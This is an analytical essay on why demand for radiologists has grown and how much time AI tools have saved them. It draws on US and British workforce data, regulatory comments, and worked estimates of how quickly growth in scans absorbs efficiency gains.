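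The radiology societies' comments on Harrison.ai's petition show both motives. RSNA opposed the exemption as "inadequate and potentially harmful." The American College of Radiology asked for public performance data and independent monitoring, which would protect patients whoever reads the scan. It also suggested that if every user must be qualified to read scans without the software, the FDA could judge the software on its own accuracy and stop requiring proof that readers improve with it. That change would weaken the evidence on whether a radiologist and an AI do better together.

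Medical Protection's members are doctors, so its exclusion may reflect their interests as well as the risk. Commercial insurers' prices could help separate the two, because those insurers gain nothing by protecting radiologists. If several offered hospitals cheap coverage for AI that clears normal chest X-rays, the risk would seem to be small, while high prices after a few years of claims would suggest the opposite.

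Patients' outcomes in Europe would be better evidence, and Vara's certificate makes a comparison possible. In PRAIM, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. If nobody reads such mammograms, some of these cancers will appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Suppose the usual rate of interval cancers among these women is 1 per 1,000 and leaving their mammograms unread raises it to 1.13. A study would need about a million women in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single clinic could detect it, but national screening programs could if they pooled their records. They would also have to count the extra cancers that AI helps radiologists find in the remaining mammograms.

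If outcomes were no worse when a physician didn't read every mammogram, American rules requiring one to do so would be hard to defend on grounds of safety. A rise in late diagnoses would support the rules. Medicare could test payment rules more directly by paying a group of hospitals the same fee for a normal chest X-ray whether or not a physician read it, and seeing how many kept the physician. Some might keep the physician, as Norway's Vestre Viken hospitals did in their ChestLink pilot.

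## Why has the demand for radiologists grown?

Hospitals are short of radiologists mainly because doctors are ordering more scans per patient while the number of radiologists grows slowly. Payment rules help explain why a doctor still signs each report, but they don't explain the shortage. AI has so far saved radiologists too little time to affect the shortage much.

### Radiologists, scans and pay

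AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that a Yale team counted 38,306 practicing radiologists in the United States in 2022, 12 percent more than in 2010. The population grew almost as fast, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* gives 37,482 for 2023, counting only radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients.

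Training posts have grown faster, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025 and 1,513 in 2026. The 2026 figure combines the record 1,478 posts that Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports with posts reserved for doctors with earlier postgraduate training, taken from the results that AuntMinnie (2026) published. The 2025 figure also includes reserved posts. Ten years after Hinton's advice, medical students may be slightly less keen on the specialty, since the number of applicants fell in 2026 and 40 posts stayed empty, compared with one in 2022.

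Pay is rising quickly. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. RT Medical cites a 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, that found an average of $610,000. In that survey, radiologists' pay rose 6.6 percent, compared with 2 percent across all specialties. In May 2026 a recruiting platform found 7,469 open radiology jobs, and employers had been advertising 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

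Figures for American scan volumes are rougher. *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) equates 20 percent of the market with more than 80 million exams a year, which implies about 400 million in total. *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology* (Hall, 2026) cites research in which the wait for a radiologist's report rose by 110 percent over ten years, with most of the increase in 2022 and 2023. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the Neiman institute, a radiology policy research group, rejects claims that demand for imaging is falling.

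British figures are newer, and more complete because every radiology department answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. At the end of 2025, the National Health Service (NHS) had the equivalent of 4,513 full-time permanent radiologists. Nearly all were consultants (senior specialists), whose number had grown by an average of 3.9 percent a year since 2020. The number of complex scans, such as CT and MRI, grew by 5.9 percent a year, so each consultant had about 10 percent more of them to report than five years earlier. The gap widened in the latest year, when complex scans in England rose by 9 percent and the number of consultants in Britain rose by 4.3 percent.

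The college calculates that Britain is short of 2,313 full-time radiologists, or 32 percent of the number it needs. The college campaigns for more radiologists, and its estimate of need depends on the method. It had earlier forecast a 44 percent shortfall by 2025, as Clinical Services Journal reported in *NHS needs thousands more radiologists to keep patients safe*. There are also not 2,313 open jobs, since 38 percent of departments had a hiring freeze in 2025. But hospitals spent £362 million that year on outside companies, overtime and temporary staff to get scans reported, enough to pay about 3,000 full-time salaries.

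### How much of the job is reading

The time AI can save depends on how much of the day radiologists spend reading scans. In the 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36 percent of their time reading. In the British census it was 48 percent, including time spent reading with a trainee. Consultants spent another 16 percent on meetings where different specialists discuss patients, and 10 percent on advising other doctors and checking their requests.

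The share of time radiologists spend reading scans varies widely. The Royal College of Radiologists cites a 2020 review in which reading took up 45 percent of radiologists' planned hours on average, but less than 10 percent for some and more than 80 percent for others. A radiologist who reads from home is probably near the top of that range, because she doesn't perform biopsies or supervise the scanner, and other doctors can't stop at her desk with a question.

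Remote reading has become common. In a 2023 survey described in Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*, 79 percent of respondents said they had the option of working from home during the day. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* found that 49.3 percent of the jobs advertised by radiology groups owned by private equity could be done entirely remotely, compared with 12.8 percent of those at hospital systems. In Britain, 654 consultants now work mainly for remote-reading companies, more than twice as many as five years ago.

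American radiologists have also become more specialized. The share who do no interventional work (procedures guided by images) rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Reading scans has probably become a larger part of the job for many of them.

### How long a time saving lasts

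Suppose AI cuts the time it takes to read a scan by 30 percent, about what RADAR achieved in its reader study. A radiologist who spends 36 percent of her time reading saves 0.30 × 0.36, or 10.8 percent of her total time. If her work grows by 4 percent a year, it fills her day again after *t* years, where

0.892 × 1.04ᵗ = 1

This gives *t* = 2.9, so growth absorbs the saving in about three years. The same calculation for other jobs gives:

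| Share of time spent reading | Total time saved | Years until growth absorbs it |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (hospital staff, 2012) | 10.8% | 2.9 |
| 48% (Britain, 2025) | 14.4% | 4.0 |
| 80% (a remote reader) | 24.0% | 7.0 |

After that, the hospital has to hire again to keep up. The calculation assumes that every part of the job grows by 4 percent a year. If only the reading grew, the saving would last about nine years in all three cases, because reading time would have to grow from 70 percent of its old level back to 100 percent. But other tasks are growing too. British consultants spend about 6.4 hours a week on meetings about patients, up from about 4 hours in 2015, an increase of nearly 5 percent a year.

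AI also keeps improving, so it may save hospitals more time. A hospital whose radiologists spend 36 percent of their time reading scans could absorb 4 percent growth without hiring if AI cut reading time by about 11 percent in the first year. If they spent 80 percent of their time reading, a 5 percent cut would be enough. Companies that employ remote readers could therefore be the first to need fewer radiologists. AI would have to cut reading time by two-thirds to close Britain's existing 32 percent shortfall without hiring.

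### What AI has saved so far

Measured time savings in hospitals have mostly been smaller than 30 percent. Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago ran one of the largest studies of AI-drafted reports, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025. They compared 11,980 X-ray examinations that radiologists reported using an AI draft with the same number reported without one. The average time per report fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 percent. Other radiologists who reviewed 800 of the reports found no significant difference in accuracy.

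This was ordinary clinical work, so it is better evidence than a reader study, but the researchers did not randomly assign the cases. If the same saving applied to all reading, it would free 5.6 percent of a hospital radiologist's time, enough to absorb about a year and a half of growth. Rad AI claims its software saves close to an hour per shift, which would be about 11 percent of a nine-hour shift, roughly twice as much.

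Other studies found that AI saved no time. Radiologists took about 4 percent longer with AI in the experiment on chest X-rays and patient history, and the blood clot software did not shorten the average time from request to diagnosis. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a large radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, that he makes more decisions every day with AI because he has to check its output.

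Many radiologists still make little use of AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of American radiologists used it at all, while Issue Number One puts routine use at around 30 percent in 2025. The second figure is probably lower because it counts only routine use. In Britain, 75 percent of departments used AI in 2025, including those with only one tool. The census also asked what departments used AI for and whether it had changed their workload.

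| Use of AI | Departments using it | Users reporting less work | Users reporting more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting images | 58% | 13% | 15% |
| Taking images | 41% | 16% | 32% |
| Sorting the worklist | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Staff schedules | 13% | 15% | 25% |
| Referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 0% |

Most users of every kind of tool reported no change. These reports are department heads' opinions, not measurements, and some of the tools were new. The good result for drafting software also comes from very few departments. The 52 English hospital trusts with hiring freezes were 39 percent of England's total, so England has about 130 trusts and Britain has perhaps 160 comparable bodies. Eleven percent of 160 is about 18 departments, and only about four of those said drafting software had reduced their work.

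Software that helps take images was the most likely to add to radiologists' work. The college suggests that the software lets scanners handle more patients, which gives radiologists more scans to read. A hospital might welcome this even though its radiologists are busier.

### From film to digital images

Faster reading could also increase the number of scans, as seems to have happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the change. At American hospitals, the typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors had more reason to order a scan when the report was likely to arrive in time to be useful.

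Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent. Doctor visits did not rise as much, so the average visit led to more imaging. Mousa says no radiologists lost their jobs.

Radiologists spend fewer hours reading scans unless the number of scans grows as fast as their productivity. If productivity for CT rises by 98 percent and the number of scans by 60 percent, radiologists spend 1.60/1.98, or 81 percent, as many hours on CT as before. For X-rays, with the same growth in scans but a 27 percent productivity gain, hours rise by about a quarter. The number of CT scans may have grown faster than the 60 percent average, and a Canadian hospital's productivity gains may not apply to American hospitals. Scanners also got faster during those years, so some of the extra scans would probably have happened even if radiologists had kept using film.

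If AI cut reading time by 30 percent, the number of scans would have to rise by 43 percent to keep total reading hours the same (1/0.7 = 1.43). Lower prices are unlikely to cause such a large increase. Suppose a CT scan costs $200, of which $40 pays for the reading. If the hospital passes on the whole 30 percent saving on the reading, the price of the scan falls by $12, or 6 percent. Even if each 1 percent cut in price led doctors to order 2 percent more scans, orders would rise by only 12 percent. Medicare sets its fees in advance, so the price might not fall at all.

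Shorter waits could have a larger effect, as they seem to have had with digital images. In England, radiologists reported more than a million scans later than the 28-day target in 2024–25, so faster reading would help many patients. But other steps also cause delays. In 2025, 22 percent of patients waited more than six weeks for the scan itself. *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* (Allegretto, 2025) reports that American vacancy rates for imaging staff are at or near record highs, and Jones puts the shortage in the San Francisco area at about 600 technologists, on top of the 2,920 who work there. Faster reading can't produce many more scans without people to run the scanners.

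### Age, ordering habits and training places

People over 65 have scans at least twice as often as younger people, according to Issue Number One, so an aging population needs more imaging. But aging can explain only a small part of the recent growth. Becker's Hospital Review's *No end in sight for radiologist shortage* describes a projection that, if imaging rates stayed as they are now, the number of scans in the United States would grow by 16.9 to 26.9 percent by 2055, which is less than 1 percent a year. The number of scans in England grew by 5.9 percent in a single year. Most of that increase must come from doctors ordering more scans for similar patients.

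The growth in scanning is clearest in emergency departments. In England, the number of CT scans they ordered doubled between 2016–17 and 2023–24, while the number of visits per person stayed about the same. Eric Christensen, research director of the Neiman institute, told Issue Number One that a busy emergency doctor may find it easier to send a patient for a scan than to do a full physical examination. Doctors may also order scans to protect themselves against lawsuits. The Royal College of Radiologists says new guidelines often call for more imaging without a plan for who will read it. The college thinks many of the scans are unnecessary, so part of the shortage of radiologists may come from doctors ordering too many.

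The supply of radiologists can't adjust quickly. Enough people want to train in Britain, where 11 applied for each first-year training post in 2025, up from 4 in 2013. But English hospitals have to pay half the cost of each post and sometimes turn posts down. American hospitals added only about 360 training posts between 2010 and 2025, and more radiologists are leaving the profession. The American College of Radiology reports that the share who leave each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, which is around 530 more departures a year in a workforce of about 38,000.

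In a 1970 article on the "Manpower Shortage in Radiology," Herb Abrams already blamed the steady rise in examinations, according to *No One Thing*, an American College of Radiology column. But *The U.S. Radiologist Workforce* (2025), a review by an expert panel, also describes periods when jobs were scarce and radiologists worried about a surplus.

### Did AI cause the growth?

Mousa's article ends with the claim that "the better the machines, the busier radiologists have become." Both trends are real, but the first may not have caused the second. Emergency CT scans in England were already increasing in the late 2010s. In 2016 the American market had only 25 AI radiology products, according to Issue Number One. AI also saves most departments no time, so it can't have made scans much cheaper or quicker to get.

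The strongest evidence that AI has added to demand comes from software that speeds up scanners, since a third of its British users reported more work. AI also gives radiologists some extra scans to read when it picks women for an MRI after a clear mammogram. Neither is likely to account for much of the growth.

A proper test would compare hospitals that adopted AI with similar hospitals that did not. If scans rose by 15 percent over three years at the first group and by 10 percent at the second, AI might be responsible for the extra 5 points. But if the first group was already growing that much faster before it bought AI, the effect would be zero. The risk of mistaking earlier growth for an effect of AI is serious, because busy hospitals have more reason to buy it. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that the shortage is pushing hospitals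 to buy AI for extra capacity. In the blood clot study, the number of scans had been rising for years before the software arrived.

Researchers could test whether AI increases demand for scans by having hospitals start using the same AI at randomly chosen times. If AI increases demand by making reading faster, reading times should fall first, then waits for reports, and only then should doctors order more scans. The increase should also be largest for the scans that the AI helps to read. If a hospital bought software for chest CT and orders for ultrasound then rose as much as orders for chest CT, something else would probably be the cause.

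### What rising employment can and can't show

Employment of radiologists can rise even while AI does work they used to do. Suppose a hospital group has 100 radiologists, and the number of scans grows by 50 percent over ten years. Without AI, the group would need 150 radiologists. If AI does a fifth of the work, equivalent to 30 radiologists, the group still needs 120, which is 20 more than it started with.

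During a shortage, the number of employed radiologists is an especially poor measure of what AI can do. Hospitals hire nearly every radiologist they can find and afford, so that number depends mostly on how many people began training years earlier and how many have left the profession. If AI suddenly halved the need for new radiologists, American hospitals might first fill their open jobs faster, and the number employed could keep rising for years.

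Pay and waiting times should react sooner. If AI were replacing much of radiologists' work, each radiologist would handle more scans without reports taking longer, and employers would have less reason to raise pay. In the United States, pay was still rising quickly in the latest surveys, and reports were taking much longer by 2023. This suggests AI has replaced little of radiologists' work so far. These trends are weak evidence about what AI could replace, because hospitals that must have a physician read every scan would need radiologists even if the software made no mistakes.
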